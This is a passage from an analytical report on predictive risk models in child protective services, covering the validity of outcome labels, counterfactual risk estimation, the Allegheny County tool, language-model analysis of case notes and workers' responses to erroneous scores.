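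Researchers tested this account using the National Survey of Child and Adolescent Well-Being (NSCAW), which covers investigated families. Caseworkers rated the harm to each child and the strength of the evidence, regardless of the official finding. They rated the harm as moderate or severe for 28 percent of children. According to Cross and colleagues, Drake's model matched the official finding for 85 percent of children, and evidence predicted the finding better than harm did.

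For 9 of every 100 children, the caseworker saw moderate or severe harm but the agency did not substantiate the report. That is about a third of the children whom caseworkers considered harmed. The evidence was insufficient for five of those nine children and sufficient for the other four. The 85 percent match may be too high, because caseworkers who had already made a finding could have adjusted their other answers to fit it.

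In a Canadian survey of 11,562 investigations, workers were more likely to substantiate a report if it came from the police or if the parents were uncooperative, but the researchers concluded that clinical factors, such as signs of physical or emotional harm, mattered most. Eleven American states made services depend on substantiation at the time of the presentation, which gave caseworkers who wanted to help a family a reason to substantiate.

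### Do substantiated cases turn out worse?

*Defining Maltreatment according to Substantiation* (Hussey, Marshall and colleagues, 2005) compared children with substantiated and unsubstantiated maltreatment reports, who should differ later if substantiation separates maltreated children from the rest. The study covered 806 children at four American sites, all of whom had been reported between the ages of four and eight. At age eight, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of ten measures of behaviour and development, with or without adjustment for earlier functioning, earlier maltreatment and family background.

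Both groups consisted of reported children, so the result does not mean that reports are meaningless. If many of the unsubstantiated reports were true, the two groups should look alike. For example, if every child in the substantiated group and 60 percent of the unsubstantiated group had experienced similar maltreatment, the difference between the groups would be only 40 percent of the maltreatment's true effect. Hussey and colleagues also caution that their sample was at unusually high risk and that they could not control for the effects of social services.

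Kohl, Jonson-Reid and Drake (2009), in *Time to Leave Substantiation Behind*, used the national survey to examine what agencies recorded next. Their sample was 1,820 children who had no known earlier reports and stayed at home after the investigation. The presentation gives the results:

| Later event | First report substantiated | First report unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Any new report | 15.3% | 18.0% |
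| Substantiated new report | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| Foster care | 5.3% | 3.7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Kohl and colleagues concluded that agencies should stop using the finding to decide who gets services, and should keep data on every case that is not clearly mistaken or malicious. Poverty and developmental problems better predicted which children would return.

The table is weaker evidence of equal risk than the conclusion suggests. The rate of substantiated new reports was almost twice as high after a substantiated first report, and the presenters thought the sample was probably too small to confirm the difference. The sample also excluded children whom the agency removed immediately, whose cases probably included some of the most serious substantiated ones.

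Services also make it harder to compare rates of new reports between substantiated and unsubstantiated cases. In fiscal 2007, 62 percent of children classified federally as "victims" received services after a report, compared with 31 percent of other children. If the services work, a substantiated group that began at higher risk could end up with the same rate of new reports as an unsubstantiated group. *Substantiation and Recidivism* (Drake, Jonson-Reid and colleagues, 2003) followed cases for four and a half years and found that unsubstantiated cases often returned at rates as high as substantiated ones. But according to the presentation's summary, substantiated neglect carried 2.5 times the risk of a new report and 3.6 times the risk of foster care, and substantiated cases were much less likely to return when they received services.

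Fuller and Nieto excluded families whose cases the agency had opened for services or foster care. They used propensity-score matching, which estimates each child's chance of a substantiated finding from recorded characteristics and pairs children with similar chances but different findings. After matching, children with substantiated reports were significantly more likely to have a new report. They argue that some children with unsubstantiated reports were maltreated but the agency lacked evidence, while others were never maltreated.

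Whether a report is substantiated gives some information about risk, but a developer who treats every unsubstantiated report as a case without maltreatment will mislabel many maltreated children. Researchers can look for such errors by asking the parents. *The impact of contamination bias when replicating maltreatment effects*, for example, describes using a questionnaire about parents' behaviour to find maltreatment among children whose reports were unsubstantiated.

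### Removal

Removal is a more serious step than substantiation and usually needs a judge's approval, so it may seem a better measure of danger. *Better Together* describes removal within two years as an outcome that "implies high risk of maltreatment".

Federal figures for 44 states in fiscal 2007 show that removal and classification as a victim often did not coincide. Agencies removed 205,558 children after a report, and 84,274 of them, or 41 percent, were not classified as victims. This group probably included siblings of maltreated children and children whom the agency considered to be in danger but who had not yet been harmed. Of the children classified as victims, 79 percent stayed at home. A model of removal counts all of these victims as negative cases, including any who suffered serious harm but could safely stay because the abuser had left.

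Removal also depends on what alternatives the agency has. Suppose two children are in equal danger from their mothers' drug use. One lives near a treatment centre that takes mothers with their children, and the agency lets the family stay together there. The other lives in a county with no such centre and enters foster care. A model trained on these removals would treat the second county as more dangerous.

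Whether removal reflects danger to the child or the decisions of caseworkers and courts is especially important when comparing racial groups. Chouldechova and colleagues used removal as the outcome in their study of the Allegheny tool. Suppose that 40 percent of Black children and 25 percent of white children with the same score enter foster care. If removal measured only danger, the score would underestimate the danger to Black children. If caseworkers and courts remove Black children more readily, the score could be correct about danger and removal a biased measure of it, and removal records cannot show which explanation is right.

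### Hospital visits as an outside check

Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the county's reports to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which treats most of the county's children, to check whether their removal model predicts danger to children or only how the child-welfare system responds. The hospital records cover families with private insurance as well as those on public programmes, and the decision to take an injured child to hospital does not depend on a hotline worker.

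A model trained only on removals also separated children with very different rates of injury. In a test that covered 47,305 children, the rate of hospital visits for any injury was 14.5 per 100 among those in the top 5 percent of risk scores and 4.9 per 100 among those in the bottom half. The rates were 2.0 and 0.2 for injuries from abuse, and 1.0 and 0.1 for suicide attempts and self-harm.

As a placebo test, the developers checked for a link between the scores and cancer, and found none. Maltreatment does not cause childhood cancer, so a link would have suggested that high-scoring children simply go to hospital more often.

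The team repeated the check for the second version of the tool, comparing reports that met the criteria for its high-risk warning with all other reports. The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and a ratio of 1 means the odds are the same for both sets of reports.

| Hospital visit after the report | All children | Black children | Other children |
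|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The injury ratios are above 1 in both groups, which is the best evidence that a model trained on removals also predicts harm to some degree. The ratios are lower for Black children, so the warning is worse at distinguishing those who will be injured from those who will not. One possible explanation is that removals of Black children depend less on danger.

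The placebo test was less reassuring for the other children, whose odds ratio for cancer was 1.68 (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), not far below the ratio for injuries. Some of the link between scores and injuries in this group may therefore come from greater use of the hospital. But cancer is rare, so the result could also be due to chance.

Hospital records cannot show how much the model adds to a simple measure of poverty. Poor children may have more accidents as well as more removals, in which case a score based on poverty alone would also predict injuries. Hospital records also miss most neglect, since a child who is often hungry or alone may never need emergency treatment. Comparing scores with hospital records could also understate the model's accuracy, because the agency removed some high-scoring children before they could be injured at home.

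A similar test in New Zealand supports using substantiation as a label. For *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein trained a model to predict substantiated maltreatment among children born in 2010, then scored those born in 2011. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics (2018), the model could identify at birth the children most likely to be hospitalised or die by age three.

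A model can also be trained to predict a medical diagnosis of maltreatment instead of an outcome recorded by the child-welfare agency. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* tested this with insurance claims for children aged ten and under. The model found 98.5 percent of the maltreated children but also flagged about 90 percent of the others, and its AUC was only 0.62. A label from outside the agency does not help much if the features contain too little information to predict it.

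### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Even a perfectly recorded outcome would be missing for many families. Suppose an agency wants to know how likely a new report is if it does not investigate. Let *T* be 1 if the agency investigates and 0 if it screens the report out. Let *Y*⁰ be 1 if the family would have a new report without an investigation, and *Y*¹ be 1 if it would have one after an investigation. The recorded outcome is:

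*Y* = *T* × *Y*¹ + (1 − *T*) × *Y*⁰

Each family gives the agency only one of the two answers:

| Outcome | Agency investigated | Agency screened out |
|---|---|---|
| New report without an investigation (*Y*⁰) | Never seen | Seen |
| New report after an investigation (*Y*¹) | Seen | Never seen |
| Removal following an investigation | Seen | Rarely seen, and only after a later call |

The problem of selective labels can put the riskiest families at the bottom of a ranking. Suppose that, without an investigation, 40 percent of families in serious trouble and 15 percent of families with milder problems would have a new report. The agency investigates 90 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, and its help cuts the rate among investigated families to 10 percent in both groups. Overall, 13 percent of the families in serious trouble and 14 percent of those with milder problems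 would then have a new report, so a model that accurately predicts new reports would rank the families in serious trouble lower.

The records would contain new reports for 13 percent of the families in serious trouble (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40) and 14 percent of those with milder problems (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 15). A model trained on all the records would therefore rate the families with milder problems as slightly riskier. If the agency used these ratings and stopped investigating the families in serious trouble, the share of them with new reports would rise to 40 percent.

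The current Allegheny model estimates the chance of removal if the agency investigates, and it is trained only on investigated reports. Its estimates hold for screened-out reports only if those families, had they been investigated, would have had the same chance of removal as investigated families with the same recorded features. That may not be true. If hotline workers screen in calls where the caller sounds frightened, and the data do not record this, investigated families will be in more danger than screened-out families with identical records, and the model would overestimate the risk for the screened-out families.

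### Estimating risk without an investigation

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, developed a way to estimate *Y*⁰ for every family. They train a model only on screened-out reports, where *Y*⁰ is visible, and apply it to all reports. The approach rests on three assumptions:

- **Consistency.** Investigating one family does not change the outcome for another.
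- **Exchangeability.** The data include everything that influences both the decision to investigate and the outcome without an investigation.
- **Positivity.** Every report has some chance of being screened out.

Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to defend, because no test on the data can confirm it. Coston and colleagues consider it reasonable in Allegheny because they had most of the information that hotline workers used, including their own ratings of risk and danger. *Better Together* notes that in Larimer County, Colorado, the written details of a call do not reach the state's servers, so exchangeability would be harder to defend there. Positivity fails in Allegheny for allegations of abuse or severe neglect, since the county must investigate them. The researchers suggest leaving out reports where the decision is nearly certain.

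Testing such a model is also difficult, because the correct answer is missing for every investigated family. Coston and colleagues use a "doubly robust" estimate, which averages the following quantity over all reports:

*s*(*X*) + (1 − *T*) / (1 − *π*(*X*)) × (*Y* − *s*(*X*))

*X* stands for the recorded features, *s*(*X*) is the model's estimate of the risk without an investigation, and *π*(*X*) is the estimated chance that the agency investigates. The second part corrects the model's errors using only screened-out reports. It gives more weight to those that the agency would usually have investigated, because they stand in for many families whose outcome is missing.

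In a hypothetical group of 100 families in serious trouble, the agency investigates 90 and screens out 10, and 4 of those 10 have a new report. A model wrongly estimates the risk of a new report for a screened-out family at 30 percent, which would mean 3 new reports among the 10 instead of 4. Each screened-out family has a weight of 10, so the correction is 10 × (4 − 3) / 100, or 10 percentage points, which raises the estimate to the correct 40 percent. If the model's estimate had been right but the weights wrong, the correction would have been zero and the answer still right. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because it fails only if both the model's estimate and the weights are wrong.

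The researchers applied the method to more than 30,000 Allegheny calls with over 1,000 features each. They used a new report within six months as the label. They could not use removal because the records show it only for families under investigation, so the researchers could not use them to estimate the risk without an investigation.

The usual test, against the recorded outcomes, ranked an ordinary model trained on all the outcomes above the new model. The doubly robust test reversed the ranking. The ordinary model underestimated risk for both Black and white families, while the new model's estimates were accurate for both. The usual test had made the new model look unfair by race because the agency had intervened more often with Black families, which reduced their recorded rate of new reports.

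Since the doubly robust test depends on the same assumptions as the new model, Coston and colleagues also checked how well both models' scores predicted removal, a later decision that neither model was trained to predict. The ordinary model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, while the new one had an AUC of 0.62. If the agency investigated the half of reports with the highest scores, the ordinary model would screen out nearly 50 percent of the children whom the agency had removed, compared with 27 percent for the new model.

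This is strong evidence that ignoring the effect of investigations can produce a bad model. But the check depends on caseworkers removing the children in most danger, so it relies on the same imperfect label as the Allegheny tool. The method also doesn't correct the faults of new reports as a measure of danger. If neighbours call repeatedly about a family because of a feud, the model can correctly estimate the chance of another call and still be wrong about the danger.

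Fairness corrections can go wrong for the same reason. Coston and colleagues simulated two groups that benefited equally from an intervention, but one was more likely to receive it. Among people who would have had the bad outcome without help, the model at first underestimated risk equally in both groups. After a standard adjustment to equalise its errors on the recorded outcomes, it underestimated their risk more in the group that had received less help.

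### The dispute over Allegheny's design

Marissa Gerchick and colleagues at the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) argue in their 2023 audit that technical choices in the Allegheny tool work as policy decisions. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both organisations, lists three of their objections: risk by association, collecting too much data, and having no way to amend past data. HRDAG (2023) quotes the team as saying that some predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families and offer them no recourse.

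The second version of the tool illustrates the objection about past data. One feature records whether each person in a report has ever received a behavioural health service, and it stays the same however long ago the treatment ended. Another counts the days since the last service, which at least lets the model distinguish an old problem from a recent one. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the tool reportedly came under legal scrutiny because such records can reveal a disability.

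The same paper describes the disagreement over using data from public programmes. Critics say appearing in these records is mainly a sign of poverty, so using them increases the scrutiny of poor families. The developers reply that using the extra data may be justified if it makes the predictions more accurate.

Allegheny County had taken a similar position four years before the audit. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), the county's Department of Human Services agreed with two ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, that not using the most accurate way of predicting risk would itself be ethically troubling. This is a serious argument because a less accurate tool would miss more children in danger and send investigators to more families who do not need them.

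However, the argument depends on which outcome the model predicts accurately. If poor families are more likely to lose their children than richer families in the same situation, data on poverty will improve predictions of removal without improving predictions of harm. The hospital study suggests that the scores reflect more than the agency's habits, but it did not test whether each source of data improved predictions of injuries. Comparing how well models with and without the disputed features predict hospital visits would address the disagreement more directly than another AUC for removal.

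Someone could accept that a parent's past psychiatric treatment accurately predicts injuries and still think it wrong to count that treatment against the parent, especially if doing so discouraged others from seeking treatment.

### When policy changes the label

The meaning of a label can also change while the database field keeps the same name. When a state introduces alternative responses, some families no longer receive a finding. Suppose a state investigates 1,000 reports a year and substantiates 200. It then moves 400 lower-risk reports to an alternative response, including 40 that it would have substantiated, so it now substantiates 160. The substantiation rate would change even if nothing had changed for the children. It would fall from 20 to 16 percent if a developer counted the 400 reports as unsubstantiated, but rise to 27 percent if the developer left them out, because 160 of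 the remaining 600 reports are substantiated.

The federal definition of a victim has also changed. Cross and colleagues describe an older version that counted some children who received an alternative response, under the category "alternative response victim". The later definition quoted by ICF (2021) excludes all such children. A developer who uses the federal classification as a label across both periods would combine two different outcomes.

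The shift was much larger in Canada, where substantiated maltreatment outside Quebec rose from 9.6 to 21.7 cases per 1,000 children between 1998 and 2003. Substantiated exposure to domestic violence more than tripled, while substantiated sexual abuse fell. Most provinces had moved towards formal risk assessment in the late 1990s, and Cross and colleagues suspect that part of the increase came from investigations of possible future harm. The share of substantiated cases in which the child was placed away from home fell from 11 to 8 percent, which suggests that the typical substantiated case had become less serious. A model trained on the 1998 cases would have used labels based on a narrower meaning of "substantiated" than workers used in 2003.

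Laws can also change what happens after a removal. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) describes the Adoption and Safe Families Act of 1997, which requires states to move to end parents' rights once a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care. A mother who needed two years to recover from an addiction might have lost her parental rights under this law, when she might have got her child back before it. A model that predicts whether children go home would need retraining after such a law, even if families' problems had not changed.

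A risk model can change the labels in later data. Since Allegheny County introduced the second version of its model, the highest-risk reports have gone to investigation by default, and a supervisor who disagrees must give written reasons. The county later added a recommendation to screen out reports with low scores if every child is at least 12. The more closely supervisors follow these recommendations, the less the records show about what would have happened under the opposite decision.

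If supervisors screen out only 20 of 1,000 high-risk reports, each of those 20 families would represent 50 in Coston and colleagues' method. If one more of the 20 were reported again, the estimated risk for all 1,000 would rise by five percentage points.

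## Studies comparing case notes with coded fields

Most risk models in use rely on coded fields, but caseworkers put much more of what they know into their notes. A coded field may hold "drug abuse: yes", while the notes may add which drug, who saw the parent use it and when the parent stopped. Field, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, collected 3.1 million contact notes that workers in one unnamed county wrote between about 2010 and November 2020. The average case had 128 notes of about 157 words each, or roughly 20,000 words.

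### Notes and risk forms in Washington State

Caseworkers in Washington State rated risk on a form and also described it in their notes. More than 30 states have adopted the form, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM). In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) compared the ratings with the notes for about 2,000 cases. They used an existing data set in which researchers had read the notes and converted them into numbers. For example, a head injury could score from 1 (no marks) to 6 (permanent disability or death).

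The comparison looked for cases where the notes described at least moderate risk but the caseworker had marked "no risk" on the form, and cases where the notes explicitly described no risk but the caseworker had marked "moderate" or higher.

| Risk factor | Cases with risk in the notes: share marked "no risk" on the form | Cases with no risk in the notes: share marked moderate or higher on the form |
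|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic hardship | 27.2% | – |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's poor emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Caregiver does not recognise the problem | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Child unable to protect himself or herself | 2.3% | 45.4% |

If a developer used the form's rating of the home as a feature, nearly a third of the homes that caseworkers described as unsafe would enter the model as safe. The first column also leaves out milder disagreements, such as cases with serious risk in the notes but a rating of "low" on the form.

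The study had no third source to establish which record was right. The same caseworker wrote both, and Saxena, Repaci and colleagues suggest several reasons why they differ. The form may have had no suitable place for a concern, the risk may have changed during the investigation, or the caseworker may have written the notes later and remembered different things. Some mismatches may not be errors. A caseworker might record sexual abuse as high risk on the form, then write in the notes that the child is no longer in danger because the mother has taken steps to protect her. Similarly, a baby cannot protect himself in any home, which may explain the 45 percent in the last row.

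The form also relied a lot on personal judgement. The parent's cooperation with the agency was the strongest predictor in a model of the form's overall risk rating, with an odds ratio of 1.52. Caseworkers rate cooperation from their own impressions, so a parent's distrust of the agency could raise their risk rating.

### Substance problems in Michigan's investigation summaries

Few agencies could pay people to read every note. Perron, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting substance-related problems in narrative investigation summaries of child abuse and neglect*, tested whether a computer could read them instead. Michigan's coded data had a single item on substance abuse, which covered only the caregiver and came from a risk form. A state audit had found improper risk assignments in 37 percent of cases because of human or software errors.

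The researchers obtained 75,809 summaries of substantiated investigations from 2015 to 2017, which averaged 472 words. Social-work students coded 2,956 of them by hand, looking for a substance problem anywhere in the family. They did not count cases that involved only cannabis, because caseworkers reported it inconsistently and the state's marijuana policies kept changing.

The simplest model counted phrases such as "getting high", subtracted phrases such as "no drug use", and flagged any summary with a score above zero. It matched the human coders on 78 percent of the test summaries and overestimated the statewide rate by about half. Random forests, which learned the relevant words from the hand-coded summaries, matched the coders on about 93 percent. They identified roughly 85 percent of the problems the coders had found and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other summaries.

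These figures compare the model with people who read the same text, and neither the model nor the readers can find a problem that the caseworker left out. Suppose 400 of 1,000 families have a drug problem, and caseworkers mention it in the summaries for 300 of them. A model with the error rates above would agree with human readers on 93 percent of the summaries, but it would flag only 258 of the 400 families with a problem, or about 65 percent. Perron, Victor and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates how common substance problems are.

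The study also did not measure how often the summaries revealed a problem that the coded item missed. The Washington comparison is better evidence on that question.

### What language models can find

Large language models can follow written instructions, so researchers no longer have to train a separate model for each problem. Studies usually report their agreement with human coders as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

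κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If exactly half of the summaries in a test have the problem, chance agreement is 50 percent, so a kappa of 0.74 means the model classified 87 percent of the summaries correctly.

Qi, Perron and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance*, built four tests of this kind from Michigan summaries. Each had 250 summaries with the problem and 250 without. They tried several open models small enough to run on an agency's own computer. A model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training) did well when it could reason before answering, and took about three seconds per summary:

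| Problem | Source of the correct answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Opioids | List of drug names and slang | 0.96 |
| Substance problems in general | Student coders | 0.93 |
| Firearms | List of firearm terms | 0.89 |
| Domestic violence | Student coders | 0.74 |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.93 to 0.96 that includes firearms, but its detailed results give 0.89.)

Domestic violence was probably hardest because caseworkers often describe it without using any distinctive word. Qi and colleagues point out that a note about "mother's boyfriend" could describe a threat or someone who protects the child. The largest model they tried, with 32 billion parameters, reached 0.85. The student coders had agreed with each other at 0.84, though on a sample with a different mix of cases. The opioid result is less impressive than it looks because the correct answers came from a word list, which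 a model can match without much understanding of the family.

Balanced tests can also overstate how often a model's flags are correct when a problem is rare. *Prevalence and context of firearms-related problems in child protective service investigations* found firearm terms in only 3.2 percent of the 75,809 Michigan summaries. Suppose a model finds 90 percent of the summaries that involve firearms and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In a balanced test, where half the summaries involve firearms, 99 percent of its flags would be correct. In 10,000 ordinary summaries, it would correctly flag 288 and wrongly flag about 97, so about three-quarters of its flags would be correct.

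Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) took on the harder task of identifying which substances are involved. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, they used a 20-billion-parameter model to classify investigation narratives from a Midwestern state. An expert reviewed 900 records. When the model identified alcohol or opioids, it was correct every time in samples of 100. It was correct 99 percent of the time for cannabis and stimulants, and 92 percent for sedatives. Kappa for these five categories ranged from 0.94 to 1.00.

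The model did badly on two rare categories. Only 56 percent of its flags for hallucinogens and 35 percent of its flags for inhalants were correct. It flagged inhalants in one narrative that mentioned tubes for "inhaling or snorting drugs", although the drugs were cocaine and heroin. In another, it classified the acid used to prepare crack cocaine as LSD.

These results show how far a reader can trust a flag, but the researchers did not measure how many cases the model missed for individual substances. They also ran the model twice on about 15,000 records. Agreement between the runs was above 92 percent for each of the four main substances, but this includes thousands of records with no flag in either run. For stimulants, the model flagged 1,647 records in both runs and 484 in only one, so the runs disagreed on 23 percent of the records flagged at least once. That may be acceptable for estimating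 a statewide trend, but it would be a serious problem if the flag affected a decision about one family.

### When a mention is not a problem

Reviewers in the firearms study confirmed that 96 percent of the flagged summaries concerned a firearm, and 79 percent of those described a firearm-related problem. A developer who treated every firearm term as a sign of danger would therefore be wrong about roughly a quarter of the flagged families.

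The 2026 substance study has a similar difficulty because its model is instructed to mark a substance as present even if the narrative mentions it only in connection with treatment or recovery. A mother who has taken methadone for years and no longer uses heroin would get the same opioid flag as a mother who overdosed last week.

Prescriptions can cause the same confusion. Suppose the pills Leo Carter swallowed were sleeping tablets from Dana's doctor. Once the system had classed the case as substance-related, the model would follow its instructions and flag a sedative, even if Dana had not misused it. An agency could ask for more detail, such as whether the use is current, but it would have to test each added distinction separately against human readers.

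Some narratives do not include the specific substance. The researchers reviewed 100 records in which the model had detected a substance problem but no specific substance. In 92 of them, the caseworker had written only a general term, such as "drug use" or "addiction".

### Timing, services and reasons

A single "neglect" code does not distinguish a child left alone for an evening from a child with no food in the house, but case notes can. *What Does Child Protective Services Investigate as Neglect?* (2022) used coded fields and narratives from 295 California neglect investigations to find out what had led to them. Inadequate supervision was among the most common types of neglect investigated.

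The notes also record how a family's situation changes over time. In a 2023 study of a Midwestern agency, Saxena and colleagues used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to trace what caseworkers wrote about during a case. Besides the parents' problems, the notes covered services, court procedures and pressures created by the child-welfare system itself. These factors changed and affected one another, so a risk score from any one day gave an incomplete picture of the family. A model that has only coded fields might treat a missed visit as the mother's failure, even if a caseworker had written in the notes that nobody had arranged transport.

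It is less clear that this extra information improves predictions. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which families at a Midwestern agency would get their children back. They had notes and outcomes for 277 families, and scores from two risk forms for some of them. Parents fill in one form about their attitudes to parenting, and caseworkers fill in the other about how the family functions.

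The best model based only on form scores was 86.4 percent accurate, but it identified just 16.7 percent of the families who were not reunited. A model based on topics in the notes identified 35.7 percent. Moon and colleagues point out that guessing "not reunited" half the time would have identified 50 percent. This comparison is harsh because such guesses would also mislabel half of the reunited families.

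The improvement from 16.7 to 35.7 percent is weak evidence in favour of notes. The form model used parents' scores, which were available for only 145 families, so the two models did not cover the same group. The scores were not missing at random, since some parents had refused the questionnaire or were in hospital or jail, and caseworkers thought other families' needs were too low to require one. The percentages may also be based on very few cases, since finding one family out of six would give 16.7 percent.

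Both models also used information that would not be available for a real forecast, because the researchers combined each family's notes from the whole case and used form scores from the end of it as well as the beginning. Even so, neither model identified most of the families who were not reunited.

Judging which notes are relevant seems to be harder for a computer than finding the name of a drug. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested language models at a large Canadian agency, using day-to-day case notes and the service plans that set out each family's goals. The models helped trace themes through a case but could not correctly identify which notes concerned the goals, especially in complex cases.

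### Whose account the notes give

Caseworkers write partly for supervisors and judges. *Parental substance use*, a study of court reports from two California counties, describes how workers used laws, risk tools and practice guidelines to frame their evidence and argue that a parent's drug use was harmful. Field and colleagues also found signs that caseworkers wrote notes to document and justify their decisions.

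Case notes that justify a decision already made can make a model look better than it is. An investigator who has decided to remove a child has good reason to describe every hazard in the home, while one who has decided to leave the child there may write more about a helpful grandmother. A model trained on those notes could predict the removal accurately by recognising the argument for it. To avoid this, a developer would have to use only notes written before the decision, and even these may reflect what the investigator already intended.

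Notes also contain other people's claims. Perron, Stoll and colleagues give the example of a neighbour's "concerns" about possible drug use in a home. In the county that Field and colleagues studied, workers often used interviewees' words, sometimes without quotation marks. A computer may then treat an angry relative's accusation as the caseworker's own observation. Copying makes this worse. If Dana's sister says once that Dana drinks, and workers repeat it in the hotline record, the investigation summary and a court report, a model that counts mentions would count her claim as three pieces of evidence.

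A careful human reader could often tell the difference, but a tool that extracts facts from notes removes much of the surrounding context. Perron, Stoll and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model return the phrases supporting each answer. Of 1,412 phrases, 93 percent appeared word for word in the narrative, and the reviewer judged 90.5 percent to be valid evidence. A caseworker can use these phrases to check a flag quickly, but they do not show whether the original statement was true.

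Field and colleagues note that families probably know some of what is in the coded data, such as a criminal record, but typically do not know what the case notes contain and have no way to contest them.

### Language and race

Field and colleagues compared notes about Black and white families, using the race that workers had entered, and found no consistent difference in the amount of text. Hotline reports about Black families had more words on average than those about white families (1,485 against 1,324), but notes on their open cases had fewer words per day (51 against 70).

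The vocabulary differed more. Words such as "belt", "shelter" and "housing" were more common in notes about Black families, and "heroin", "methadone" and "therapist" in notes about white families. These differences may largely reflect why the families came to the agency's attention. But workers also wrote "whooped", which means nearly the same as "spanked", more often about Black children, probably in part because they were repeating what families had said. A model could therefore learn a family's race from the text even if the developer removed the race field.

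Despite this, adding notes to an existing risk model did not noticeably increase racial bias in its scores. But the models tended to give higher scores to any family that already had notes, which could lead an agency to investigate the same families repeatedly.

The clearest racial bias was in finding people's names. Every tool the researchers tested missed more names of Black clients than of white clients. The tools had trouble with unusual spellings and with names that are also ordinary words, such as Ruby. If an agency used one to list the relatives who might take in a child, it could overlook more of a Black child's relatives.

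The researchers also tested tools that work out which words refer to the same person or thing. After training on the county's notes, one tool found 83.9 percent of references to treatment and support in notes about Black families and 86.1 percent in notes about white families. It found 83.6 percent of references to problems in notes about Black families and 81.6 percent in notes about white families. The test used only 80 notes, and the overall difference in performance was not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, automatic summaries would slightly overemphasise Black families' problems and white families' sources of help.

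### Keeping the text private

Names and addresses are easy to remove from a table, but the events described in a case note can identify a family even without them. Case notes may also contain health, education and drug-treatment information, which separate federal laws protect. According to Qi and colleagues, these laws generally prevent agencies from putting case records into public chatbots. An agency can use a cloud service under a suitable contract, but it has to pay for or build a specially protected environment.

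The Michigan team therefore runs open models on its own computers and sends no data outside. Qi and colleagues estimate that equipment costing $2,000 to $3,000 is enough for the 4-billion-parameter model. Running the model locally also prevents a company from changing it after the agency has tested it. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Using AI to Improve Child Welfare* also recommends keeping local control of sensitive data and starting with low-risk uses.

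Field and colleagues stored their county's case notes on an encrypted server that only approved, trained researchers could access. These precautions were stricter than those the county required of its contractors. They protect families from outsiders but do not limit how the agency itself uses the notes.

### Families without notes

Case notes can supply facts missing from the coded fields, but only if someone wrote them down. In the Carters' case, the coded fields for the teacher's call contain little beyond "neglect" and the decision to screen it out. The hotline worker's account, written seven months before the toddler swallowed the pills, also records that a seven-year-old was caring for him. A model that could process the text could use that information.

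However, notes, like coded fields, cover only families that someone has reported. The 2019 Michigan study used only substantiated investigations, so its results cannot show how common drug problems are among families whose reports the agency screened out or did not substantiate.

Using notes may even widen the gap between closely watched families and the rest. Suppose each note has a 1 percent chance of containing a mistaken or outdated remark about drugs. A family with 10 notes would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such remark. A family with 128 notes, the average for a case in the county Field and colleagues studied, would have a 72 percent chance.

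## Tools in use: observed errors, withdrawals and randomised trials

A model in use calculates its score from whatever data the database returns on the day of the call, and a worker then decides how much attention to give that score.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The hotline tool that Allegheny County introduced in August 2016 was later found to have a fault in its live data. For each new report, the tool queried the county's databases for the family's history, and some queries returned zero when the true number was higher. A parent with several earlier reports could therefore appear to have none. The error was in the connection to the records rather than in the records themselves, so a test on historical data would not have revealed it.

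The county disclosed the fault, which gave researchers a rare chance to study how hotline workers respond when a computer shows them the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with the correct inputs and found that most were the same as, or close to, the scores workers had seen. The sample of 11,802 reports excluded those that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

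At the time, a removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" label, but workers could still screen the report out with a supervisor's approval.

| Reports | Share that workers screened in |
|---|---|
| Correct removal score of 18 or more, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct removal score of 18 or more, after the tool | 71% |
| Tool displayed the mandatory label | 66% |
| Tool displayed the label by mistake | 57% |

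The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45 percent, so the tool changed which families the county investigated rather than how many. Workers screened out a third of the reports with the mandatory label, and they were more likely to reject the label when it was wrong.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range. Scores that were too high made little difference to workers' decisions except at the top of the scale.

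De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers caught many errors because they could look up the family's history themselves and had done the job before the tool existed. Workers hired later, who had always had a score, might be less likely to check it.

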